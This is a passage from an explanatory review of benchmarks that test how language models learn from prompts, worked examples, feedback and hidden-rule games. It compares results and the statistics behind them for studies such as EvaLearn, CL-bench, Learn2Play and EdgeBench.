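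In these cases, the benchmark score probably does overstate how well the model will do when given material to learn from. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the largest gain in *EvaLearn*, so not all reasoning models share this weakness. It may come from how developers trained particular models, in which case a better-trained successor might not have it.

### Advice, rules and past games

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* tests whether larger models make better use of several kinds of help, separately and together. For teaching, the researchers trained models on an instructor model's answers to mathematics problems, with or without its reply to one follow-up question per problem. Larger learners improved more. With Qwen2.5-72B as the instructor, a learner with 32 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) improved its accuracy on NumGLUE, a set of arithmetic tasks,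 by 25.7% with the follow-up replies and 18.2% without them, relative to its starting accuracy. A learner with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.0% and 3.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The paper reports the same trend across all eight of its mathematics tests. Because these gains are relative, the larger learner's advantage would be even greater in percentage points if it also started with higher accuracy.

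To test whether models can use concepts, researchers had four sizes of Qwen2.5 play six two-player text games, including poker and checkers, against a fixed Qwen2.5-32B opponent. Before some matches, the models being tested received a description of the rules and useful strategies. The description made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse in every game but helped the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models in most games. The researchers conclude that the ability to use concepts emerges with scale.

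Their second experiment with concepts had a different result. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, worked on logic puzzles, planning problems and simulated household or science tasks, with and without hints. Hints did not lower any model's score on any task. Averaged over the six tasks, they raised scores by 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 2.8 for the 14-billion, 1.7 for the 32-billion and 1.3 for the 72-billion. The larger models scored higher both with and without hints, but the smaller ones gained more, as in the invented complaint-sorting example.

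The two experiments are compatible, because the smallest model in the second is nearly five times the size of the model that did worse with hints in the first. A model may need some minimum ability to use a written strategy at all. Above that minimum, a weaker model can gain more from a hint because it has already worked out less of what the hint contains. If so, the relation between static accuracy and gain would change direction at some level of accuracy, and a linear correlation would miss the change.

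Records of earlier games had a similar effect to the rule descriptions. When prompts included up to three past games, the smallest model did worse in almost all of the games tested, and the two largest did better in most. For example, the smallest model's win rate in checkers fell from 30% to 11%, while the largest model's win rate in the board game Stratego rose from 60% to 80%. With 20 matches per condition, chance could easily produce the Stratego difference, so the trend across games is more convincing than any single result.

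More experience didn't always help. When the researchers put solved mathematics problems in the prompt, accuracy rose and then fell, dropping sharply beyond about 900 examples. A 14-billion-parameter model handled the added examples better than a 7-billion-parameter one. A model's gain can therefore depend on how many examples the test provides, and two models whose accuracy peaks at different points could swap ranks as examples are added.

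### How LearnArena compares with other benchmarks

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* builds a benchmark from these experiments, LearnArena, which gives a model all three kinds of help at once. Ten models each played eight games against Qwen2.5-32B, with 20 matches per game. Before a match, the model received a summary of the rules, chose three of its past matches to analyse, and got suggestions on them from its opponent. GPT-4o came first, winning about three quarters of its matches, and Qwen3-14B came second with 60%.

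The score is the average win rate with all this help. We can't separate learning from skill at games without a matching score from games played with no help. Qwen2.5-32B won 51% of its matches against a copy of itself, which may mean that the help did almost nothing, or that it made up for draws, which don't count as wins. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) makes the related criticism that when a test's tasks share no hidden structure for a model to discover, a model may do better simply because it has greater static ability.

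The researchers compared the ranking of models on LearnArena with their rankings on nine established benchmarks, using Spearman's rho:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rho with LearnArena |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended instructions | 0.66 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in many subjects | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 0.53 |
| WizardLM | Open-ended instructions | 0.44 |
| Self-Instruct | Open-ended instructions | 0.43 |
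| Vicuna | Open-ended instructions | 0.25 |
| ARC | School science questions | Near zero |
| Winogrande | Common sense about pronouns | Near zero |
| GSM8K | School word problems in mathematics | Near zero |

(This ARC is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, unrelated to the ARC Prize puzzles.) The paper calls all these correlations low and takes them as evidence that LearnArena measures something distinct. It suggests that following open-ended instructions is partly the same skill as learning from an instructor. That doesn't explain why the correlation for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, matches AlpacaEval's, or why Vicuna's is so far below both.

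Ten models are too few to support such fine distinctions. The 95% interval for a rho of 0.66 runs from just above zero to about 0.9, and for a rho of zero from about -0.6 to 0.6. These intervals overlap so much that MMLU and GSM8K might predict success on LearnArena equally well. A rho of 0.66 is only just significant at the 5% level, and it is not significant after correcting for the nine benchmarks tested.

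The order of six of the ten models is also largely due to chance, because their average win rates are between 45% and 51% and the sampling error, with 160 matches each, is about four points. This tends to weaken the ranking's correlation with any other benchmark. The results are consistent with MMLU being a fairly good guide to how models do in these games with help. But LearnArena doesn't measure how much the help improves them, so we can't tell whether MMLU predicts that improvement.

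### Strategies from experience, and a comparison with people

Wang and colleagues did include scores without help, and also tested whether a strategy has to come from experience. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each played five rounds of a game, reflected on the results and wrote a short strategy, which they then used in 32 test rounds. The researchers compared these scores with the models' scores under three other conditions: no strategy, a strategy the model had written from the rules alone, and a strategy that people had written.

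In Twenty Questions, a model had to identify one of 157 words by asking yes/no questions, and it scored higher the sooner it found the word. Strategies based on experience raised the three models' scores by 4% to 6% of their starting values, while strategies based on the rules alone lowered them by 9% to 48%. The small improvement evidently didn't come just from having a written plan. The useful lessons were mostly about narrowing down the word's category before guessing specific objects.

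The results from Who is Undercover are much weaker than they look. The paper reports that strategies from experience brought improvements of 10% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude and 12.5% for DeepSeek-V3. For Claude and DeepSeek-V3, that is one extra win each in 32 games, and GPT-4o's improvement is smaller. Claude won 4 games with no strategy, 5 with a strategy from experience, 10 with one from the rules alone and 11 with the human strategy. Claude could clearly benefit from a good strategy in this game, but it gained more from thinking about the rules than from having played.

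Experience helped none of the three models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that is closer to a standard benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on AIME without experience and gained least from experience in Twenty Questions. With only three models and such small differences between their gains, this is almost no evidence about whether static accuracy predicts learning.

In a longer experiment, the models played 50 rounds of Twenty Questions and kept updating their strategies. Claude did better with experience than without it, especially in the first five rounds, but this benefit then shrank. GPT-4o began to benefit slightly after 15 to 20 rounds. DeepSeek-V3 got worse after the fifth round, perhaps because mistakes accumulated in its strategy. A comparison after five rounds would therefore have overstated how well DeepSeek-V3 learned over all 50.

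Eight students played 20 rounds of the same game, and all of them averaged a higher score than Claude, the best of the three models. Wang and colleagues report that people improved noticeably after a single game and conclude that people learn faster than the models. But the average covers all 20 rounds, so it depends partly on how well someone plays at the start. People also can't forget their earlier games, so the study couldn't test how they would play later rounds without that experience. The study is convincing evidence that these students played better overall, but weaker evidence that they learned faster.

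### Newer models and repeated attempts

*EvaLearn*, *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* and Wang and colleagues all tested models that their developers have since replaced. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the *EvaLearn* problems to test later models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which now have successors too. Newer tests of learning from experience are still far from saturated. On the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which sets professional tasks in five successive levels, the best system clears 47.7% of the levels.

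In the study by Tu and colleagues, models tried the same problem up to 20 times instead of moving on to a related one. On the *EvaLearn* problems, their best average accuracy was 44.9% with no feedback, 51.7% when each model criticised its own answers, and 57.1% when they learned after each attempt whether the answer was correct. These were all reasoning models, so R1's trouble with experience doesn't seem to be a general limit on such models. On a set of research questions that required outside knowledge, though, self-criticism made most models do worse.

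Tu and colleagues also found that models with higher starting accuracy improved more, which seems to contradict the negative correlation in the *EvaLearn* scores. The correlations were 0.97 and 0.83 on two coding benchmarks, 0.33 and 0.24 on two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.50 on average over five benchmarks. But they measured improvement by normalised gain, which is higher for stronger models even when all models improve by the same number of points.

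The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference. For the nine models in *EvaLearn*, the correlation between starting level and normalised gain is still negative (about -0.34). The two studies also tested different models and gave them different kinds of experience. A strong model may be better at finding the mistake in its own answer than at using comments on a different problem. Each study tested only eight or nine models, so chance could account for much of the rest.

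Repeated attempts at one question can also raise a score without any learning that carries over to other questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, average accuracy reached 99.5% when models received feedback after each attempt on whether they were right. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model can eliminate options one by one without learning any science. Tu and colleagues treat this feedback condition as an upper bound. *EvaLearn* avoids the issue by using sequences of different problems, where the answer to one doesn't reveal the answer to the next.

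## Tests of learning new rules and facts from the prompt

Most of the tasks in *EvaLearn* and LearnArena resemble material in the models' training data, so the models' scores differ widely before they get any help. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing rules and facts that no model has been trained on and putting them in the prompt. Every model should then start near zero, so its final score and its gain are almost equal. *ICLEval* (2024), an early test of in-context learning, used short exercises in copying text from the prompt and learning rules from examples. Newer tests use whole manuals, legal codes and tables of data.

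### Manuals, laws and data written for the test

*CL-bench*, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built at Tencent and Fudan University, has 500 of these texts (contexts), with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. To keep the content new, experts invented some of it (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material (for example, by changing a scientific definition), and used obscure or very recent sources (such as manuals for new products). The prompt contains everything a task requires, so a model doesn't have to search or experiment.

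Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks to check that the tasks depended on them. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of these, compared with 23.7% of the full set with contexts. They ran this check only on GPT-5.1, but it was the best of the ten models they tested, so the others would probably also have scored close to zero.

The table shows results with the contexts provided, as percentages. The last two columns are percentages of each model's failures, and one failure can count in both.

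| Model | Tasks solved | Solved when the task is to find patterns in data or work in a simulation | Failures that ignored the context | Failures that misused the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 18.1 | 55.3 | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 11.7 | 59.3 | 65.4 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 59.7 | 65.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | 12.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 60.3 | 65.6 |
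| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 10.1 | 56.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 9.0 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 66.1 | 60.0 |

Among the ten models, those that solved more tasks tended to ignore the context in a smaller share of their failures (a correlation of -0.85). The share of failures in which a model misused the context was only weakly correlated with the share of tasks solved (0.17). In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from a software manual. It correctly refused to call a safety override that the manual didn't contain, but left out the airspace request that the manual required. Format errors appeared in 33% to 46% of failures.

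Missing information explains few of these failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements for *CL-bench* answers to the task or its context. Twelve methods for helping models use the context brought only limited gains over giving them the whole text.

Many answers were better than the scores suggest, because a model solves a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. GPT-5.2, for instance, correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of position. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion, it would solve about 17% of tasks, which is the average for the ten models. At 92%, it would solve 25%. Real errors aren't independent, but small differences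 in thoroughness could still account for much of the spread in the table. Requiring every criterion also lowers scores when models aren't given the context, since a model may meet many criteria from general knowledge and still fail the task.

Dou and colleagues don't correlate the ten models' results with their scores on standard benchmarks, so *CL-bench* doesn't show how closely the two rankings agree. They warn that good results on existing tests of long texts and instruction-following don't guarantee success. They also report that GPT-5.2's success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.1. This shows that a newer model isn't always better at using new material, but one pair of models is almost no evidence of how strongly benchmark accuracy and adaptation are related overall.

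Within *CL-bench*, models' scores on applying specialist knowledge correlate at 0.92 with their scores on data and simulations, so models that used stated facts well were usually also good at working out unstated laws. Some of this agreement may come from reading ability, since most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts below about 4,000 tokens but only 5% to 10% with contexts above 32,000. A static test of reading long documents might therefore predict *CL-bench* scores quite well.

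All ten models now have successors, so these scores don't show what the best current models can do. By June 2026, a newer model, MiniMax M3, had scored 20.5% on *CL-bench*, still below GPT-5.1. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses messy everyday material such as group chats, the best of ten models scored 19.3%. Tencent has a stake in both tests. In *Hy3 preview*, which describes one of its models, the company says it built the tests from its own business scenarios and reports gains in context learning.

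### What a hundred examples do to a ranking

*CL-bench* supplies new knowledge mostly as text. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) studied learning from examples by giving four models nine formal tasks with up to 100 solved examples. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros. Others were to check a route through a maze or calculate the balance in a vending machine. The data used as little natural language as possible, so that the models had to rely on the examples. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that learned a task perfectly should score about 95%.

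Average accuracy was highest with 50 or 100 examples on seven of the nine tasks. Standard few-shot tests such as MMLU use far fewer examples, so their scores may be well below the accuracy a model could reach with more.

The differences between models also shrank as examples accumulated, which makes a ranking based on few examples less useful. Suppose one model scores 60% and another 50% after five examples, each on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The ten-point gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the first model is almost certainly better with five examples. After 100 examples, they score 76% and 74%. This gap is only about one standard error, so the order could easily reverse in a second test. Someone with 100 examples who relied on the five-example scores would overestimate how much the choice of model matters.

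Some of the early differences probably came mostly from the format of the answers rather than the tasks themselves. With two examples and no instructions, average accuracy on five of the yes/no tasks was between 9% and 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy could fall this low because de Wynter marked answers in the wrong format as incorrect. Further examples can teach the model the right format before they teach it anything about mazes or strings.

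Models can still perform differently when given more examples. On a task that involved recognising reversed strings, GPT-4o's best score with any prompt was 77%, while Phi-3.5's was 54%. On spotting the sequence "abcabb" in a longer string, all four models reached 95% or 96%. A benchmark could still predict final scores on the first task, but scores on the second varied too little for it to predict much.

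Performance on one new task also did not reliably predict performance on a related one. With the best prompt, average accuracy was 94% for spotting "abcabb" and 63% for checking a complete route through a maze. De Wynter calls these tasks closely related because the same simple kind of machine can do both, reading from left to right with a fixed number of internal states. A person might not think them very similar, but accuracy still differed by 12 percentage points between recognising reversed strings and tracking a stack of symbols, which both require a more powerful machine with memory.

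De Wynter then tested items that differed increasingly from the examples, for instance in maze size. Accuracy fell more than three times as steeply when the prompt showed step-by-step reasoning as when it contained only examples (average slopes of -1.4 and -0.4). GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the four models. High final accuracy on items like the examples can therefore overstate how well a model has learned the underlying rule.

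The models in this study were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which are now standard, and expected them to do better but keep some of the same weaknesses. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence about current models. But the problem with early rankings is statistical, so it would also affect newer models if their scores converged in the same way.

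### A worked item in a renamed language

New rules are harder to follow when they conflict with a well-practised habit. RosettaBench's *Measuring learning, not memorisation* (2026) illustrates this difficulty, though it is a personal project rather than an established benchmark. Models must solve 150 competition problems in a version of the programming language Python with every keyword, command and operator renamed. In one version, `if` becomes `vraith` and `print` becomes `kroumspor`. Each problem has its own vocabulary, which the model must learn from six short programs shown in both ordinary Python and the renamed version.

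One problem requires the model to turn text into capitals. The six programs include the new name for Python's `.lower()`, which turns capitals into small letters, but not the name for `.upper()`, which does the reverse. The model can't know the missing name, but it can do without it:

1. Write out the capital letters from A to Z.
2. Apply the known command to each one, which turns A into a, B into b and so on.
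3. Store the pairs in a table.
4. Replace each small letter in the text with the capital paired with it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash used the known command with a table of letters. The other 14 models made up a name for `.upper()`, which would have worked in ordinary Python but whose name in this task the prompt had not given.

GPT-5.4 Nano solved 70% of problems in ordinary Python but one of 150 (0.7%) in the renamed languages. In 130 of its answers, it used real Python words instead of the new ones. Its low score therefore reflects a failure to stay in the new language, and it may still have learned some of the vocabulary. This model is also an extreme case, because across all 16 models, scores in Python and in the renamed languages have a rank correlation of 0.76. Python scores therefore still predicted much of how the models ranked in the renamed languages.

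### Wrong answers that survive a better prompt

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied a similar conflict in classification. Nine models labelled online comments from five collections, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful content. The models first labelled the comments given only the name of the task, then again with more help, such as the collection's definition, four labelled examples or both.

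In six of the models, which the researchers analysed in more detail, a correct first answer multiplied the odds of a correct answer with more help by 6.43. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If a prompt corrects 35% of a model's errors, the odds for those comments are 0.54. Multiplying by 6.43 gives odds of 3.46, or a 78% chance of a correct answer on comments that the model had already labelled correctly. (The analysis also adjusted for the model, the type of prompt and the source of the comments, so this conversion is only illustrative.)

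Overall, the prompts corrected 34.8% of errors. The error counts imply eight prompts per error, but only five of the study's prompts gave correct definitions or examples. The average therefore probably includes some prompts with a definition borrowed from another collection, which would tend to understate how much correct definitions and examples help.

The models also stated how confident they were in each answer. Prompts corrected 51.8% of errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, but 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. In a separate test, the researchers added examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider. These additions corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the confident ones.

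The models did use the prompts, labelling fewer comments as toxic when the researchers supplied a narrower definition that required an attack on a group. But their accuracy was also related to how they defined toxicity without help. The researchers asked each model what makes content toxic and measured how close its answer was in meaning to each collection's definition. After accounting for differences between collections, closeness had a partial correlation of 0.41 with accuracy before any help and 0.62 with accuracy when the prompt included examples. Models that started with a closer definition therefore still tended to be more accurate when all of them had received examples.

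Toxicity is a matter of judgement, so some of the persistent errors may be cases where the model was confidently right and the original annotators mislabelled the comment. A better prompt shouldn't change those answers, so they would make models look more resistant to correction than they are. However, Casanova and colleagues found that most errors also persisted in tests of irony and subjectivity.

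### Predicting an answer and predicting a model

The sixfold odds describe single comments, so they don't show whether a more accurate model learns more from a prompt. A model that ignores every definition and example would give the same answers before and after seeing them, so its first answers would predict its later ones perfectly even though it gained nothing. Easy comments have a similar effect, because a model is likely to get them right both times whether or not it learns anything.

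For predictions about whole models, each model has to count as one observation. The table compares accuracy without help to accuracy after a definition and four examples. The last column is the share of errors corrected, pooled over prompts. All figures are percentages except gain, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Starting level | Final level | Gain | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
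| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.3 | 83.2 | -0.1 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.6 | 83.3 | 1.7 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 2.5 | 38.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 81.0 | 80.9 | -0.1 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 83.0 | 2.5 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.5 | 80.8 | 0.3 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.8 | 82.1 | 2.3 | 31.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.0 | 82.3 | 4.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 75.4 | -1.3 | 37.5 |

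Across nine models, the score without help correlates at 0.73 with the final score (95% interval 0.13 to 0.94) and at -0.05 with the gain (-0.69 to 0.63). As in *EvaLearn*, the score without help was a reasonable guide to the final score, but there is no sign that it predicted the gain. With so few models, a substantial relation with gain in either direction is still possible.

The share of errors corrected leaves out correct answers that the prompt spoiled. Its negative correlation with starting level (-0.61, or -0.35 by rank) therefore may not mean that weaker models are easier to teach. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected a larger share of its errors than most of the other models, yet it scored 1.3 points lower with the definition and examples than without them. Normalised gain avoids this problem because it is a net figure.

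These models are also old. The study can't show where their beliefs came from, because their developers had already trained all nine to follow instructions. Separating the effects of different training stages would require other experiments.

### Information that a model takes in but doesn't use

A model can learn something new from the prompt and still give the wrong answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with unrelated words arranged on a hidden grid or line. The prompt lists the words along a long walk across the grid, so each word is a neighbour of the one before. The model is then given examples of a rule, such as replacing a word with the one two places below it, and has to apply the rule to another word.

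The researchers examined the insides of four open models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2. As the walk went on, the numbers each model uses internally to represent words became more alike for words that were neighbours on the grid. The models had evidently learned at least part of the layout, but their accuracy on the rule was only about 40% on a four-by-four grid.

The models could often apply the rule when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so that they didn't have to work out the grid. Some scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid in this condition. Their main difficulty was therefore using the layout they had inferred. The models' internal representations support this explanation, because they reflected the grid less accurately when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule.

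Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all reasoning models that have since been replaced. Some did fairly well when the words were arranged on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so they too could learn the rule from examples.

This weakness partly depends on how the test presents the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete solved cases before the question. Each case had its own walk, its own examples of the rule and its own answer, with the words in different positions, so a model couldn't just copy an answer. Nine models from seven families performed better with these cases. Lepori and colleagues had found that solved cases helped little, but they used at most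 three, all with the same arrangement of words.

Matsutani and colleagues could read the grid from the models' internal representations equally well with and without the solved cases. They then erased the information about the grid and compared the damage with the damage from erasing an unrelated part of the representation. The extra damage from erasing the grid was greater when the prompt included solved cases, which is good evidence that the cases led the models to use the grid more. They don't attribute the whole improvement to greater use of the grid, because a model can also learn shortcuts, such as ruling out unlikely words.

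A low score on a test of new material can mean that the model failed to learn the material or that it failed to apply it. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt may fix the second problem without adding any facts about the question. If two models have learned the same material but only one needs help applying it, adding examples could change which model ranks higher.

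## Learning by trial and error in unfamiliar environments

In an unfamiliar environment, a model has no manual or worked examples, so it must decide what to find out. It learns only from the results of its own actions, and its early choices affect what it can learn later. Several tests from 2026 measure how well models learn this way over repeated games, long working sessions and series of related tasks. Most of them use much newer models than *EvaLearn* did, and some suggest a different relation between a model's ability and how much it improves.

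### A game with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* has 20 text games whose rules the player must discover. In Poisoner, the player tries to poison a king at three banquets, serving him one dish from a menu of eight at each. The king accepts or refuses each dish, and the score is the percentage he accepts. In the version the models played, he accepts only dishes that are spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet, and he doesn't care whether they are sour, salty or hot. Every menu has at least one dish that meets all five requirements and at least one that fails exactly one of them. The dishes change in every episode (one complete play of the game), but the king's taste stays the same.

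A careful player can learn the rule quickly. Suppose the player assumes that each of the eight properties either must have a particular value or doesn't matter. After the king accepts one dish, $2^8 = 256$ rules are possible, because each of the dish's properties may or may not matter. If he then accepts a dish that differs only in sourness, sourness can't matter, and 128 rules remain.

In one run, Kimi K3 worked much this way. It compared accepted dishes from the first two episodes and concluded that sourness was irrelevant. In the third episode the king accepted a dish that wasn't hot, so the model ruled out temperature and then tested saltiness. In three of the five episodes of one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and refused others.

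### Better players also improved more

Li and colleagues had eleven models play five episodes of each game, or ten episodes of each of the five hardest games, and ran each series of episodes three times from scratch. They express every score as a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible one, and give the five hardest games half the total weight. All the models worked in OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets a model run programs and keep notes in files. In the table, the peak is a model's best score in a series, averaged across series.

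| Model | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 |
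| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average scores, and Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain. But Qwen's gain was only 2.2 points larger than Opus 5.5's, with a standard error of about 3.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all eleven models, peak score and gain were strongly correlated (0.89, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.97). In *EvaLearn*, the correlation between starting level and gain was -0.40.

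Peak scores and gains correlate partly because both come from the same runs. A model that happens to solve a game in its last episode raises both. Comparing peak scores in some games with gains in others removes this problem. Ten of the games repeat the same situation in every episode, and ten change it. Peak scores in the repeating games correlate at 0.63 with gains in the changing games, and peak scores in the changing games correlate at 0.80 with gains in the repeating games. Without GPT-5 Mini, by far the weakest model, the correlations are 0.56 and 0.72.

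A positive correlation is possible here because the models' scores spread out as they learned. Subtracting half the gain from a model's average score gives a rough estimate of its early score, and adding half gives its late score. By this estimate, the standard deviation across models grew from about 9 points to about 14, whereas in *EvaLearn* it fell from 13 to 12. Early scores in the games correlate at about 0.79 with gain and 0.97 with late scores.

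A model's early level in these games isn't the same as its accuracy on a general benchmark, and rankings also depend on which games are used. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest peak overall but the second-lowest in Poisoner, where its results varied widely between series.

### How the harness changes the gain

The same model can gain a lot or almost nothing, depending on what the harness carries over between episodes. Li and colleagues tested three models with six fixed methods and in OpenCode. The table gives the gains in points.

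| What carries over between episodes | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | -5.1 | 0.3 | -0.1 |
| Complete transcripts | 11.4 | 16.9 | 5.9 |
| Short reflections on each episode (Reflexion) | 11.6 | 14.8 | 3.6 |
| A bank of general lessons (ReasoningBank) | 12.3 | 8.3 | -0.4 |
| Procedures from successful episodes (Agent Workflow Memory) | 0.7 | 4.8 | -2.9 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 9.4 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
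| Whatever the model keeps in OpenCode | 21.3 | 17.1 | 9.2 |

Opus 5 did better still in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, where it gained 27.1 points. GPT-5.6-SOL gained 14.5 points in OpenCode and 22.2 in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The 22.2-point gain would move GPT-5.6-SOL from ninth to fourth among the eleven models. Li and colleagues attribute these differences partly to developers training their models in their own harnesses.

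The method also affects which model appears to learn best. Kimi K3 gained the most of the three with complete transcripts and the least with EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions between episodes. Rewriting the instructions can turn a single failure into a lasting mistake. In GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems and can combine some gems into more valuable ones. In one run, Opus 5 tried combining a single pair of gems and got worthless slag. Its instructions for the fifth episode then prohibited combining gems of that grade or higher, which ruled out recipes it hadn't tried. Its score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791.

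A model with no memory of earlier episodes can't learn from them, so the -5.1 for Opus 5 must have another cause. One possible cause is that later versions of some changing games are harder. In Roommates, where the player divides nine tenants among three rooms, all three models without memory scored 21 to 64 points lower in later episodes than in earlier ones. A model with memory can therefore learn in such a game and still show a small or negative gain. Comparing that gain with the same model's gain without memory can reveal the learning.

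OpenCode may explain some of the gap between strong and weak models. Opus 5 averaged 36.6 without memory and 53.8 in OpenCode, while GPT-5 Mini dropped from 30.5 to 22.3. Writing programs and managing files apparently helped Opus 5 and hindered GPT-5 Mini, so the correlation between peak score and gain may partly reflect skill with these tools.

### Applying a rule to a new situation

A player can improve at a repeating game by memorising a sequence of moves, but this doesn't help once the situation changes. Li and colleagues therefore had seven models play both the changing games and a version that never changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest in the unchanging version, by 4.9 points per episode, but its rate fell to 2.2 in the changing games. The rate for Opus 5 fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Across the seven models, the two rates correlate at -0.39, which is too uncertain to distinguish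 from zero, so there is no sign that a model's rate in one version predicts its rate in the other.

In one episode of SynergyCorp, a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 scored 137, the maximum, and Sonnet 5 scored 67. Opus 5 had learned to tell from the objects on a boss's desk which actions that boss would like, so it usually chose well right away. Sonnet 5 tried out actions on each new boss and used up its limited moves.

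### Comparison with people

Li and colleagues also recruited college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game without AI tools or code. The peak scores of the best player in each game averaged 84.3, slightly above Opus 5.5 in OpenCode (80.1) and Opus 5 in Claude Code (81.8). However, this compares the best of more than 20 people, selected by peak score, with a model's average over three series. The average student peaked at 43.6 and gained 10.4 points, and ten of the eleven models did better on both measures.

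The researchers suggest that the best players explore more than models do. After a drop in score, the top three players of each game immediately set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 5. This is weak evidence, because the players had only 39 such drops. Selecting players by peak score also favours those who set new records, and the figure for Opus 5 includes runs without memory.

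### Twelve hours on one task

Five or ten short episodes leave little time to learn. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software projects, office work, mathematical proofs and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The models could test their own work freely and submit it to a hidden judge, which returned scores or comments.

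In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of the submissions raised that score by at least a tenth of a point. The biggest jump came after feedback showed that the weakest part was its reconstruction of how the two black holes had moved.

Progress on a single task is uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, though, each model's best score so far, $S$, follows a smooth curve over time $t$:

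$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time the model takes to get halfway to it. The exponent $\beta$ determines how abruptly the curve rises. A model reaches three quarters of its ceiling at $3\,t_{\text{mid}}$ when $\beta = 1$, and at $1.7\,t_{\text{mid}}$ when $\beta = 2$.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0, 45.7 and 49.8 after two, four and eight hours. Those three scores are enough to solve for the parameters, which come to $S_{\max} = 54.3$, $t_{\text{mid}} = 0.83$ hours and $\beta = 1.06$. The predicted score after 12 hours is then

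$$S(12)=\frac{54.3}{1+(0.83/12)^{1.06}}=\frac{54.3}{1.059}=51.3$$

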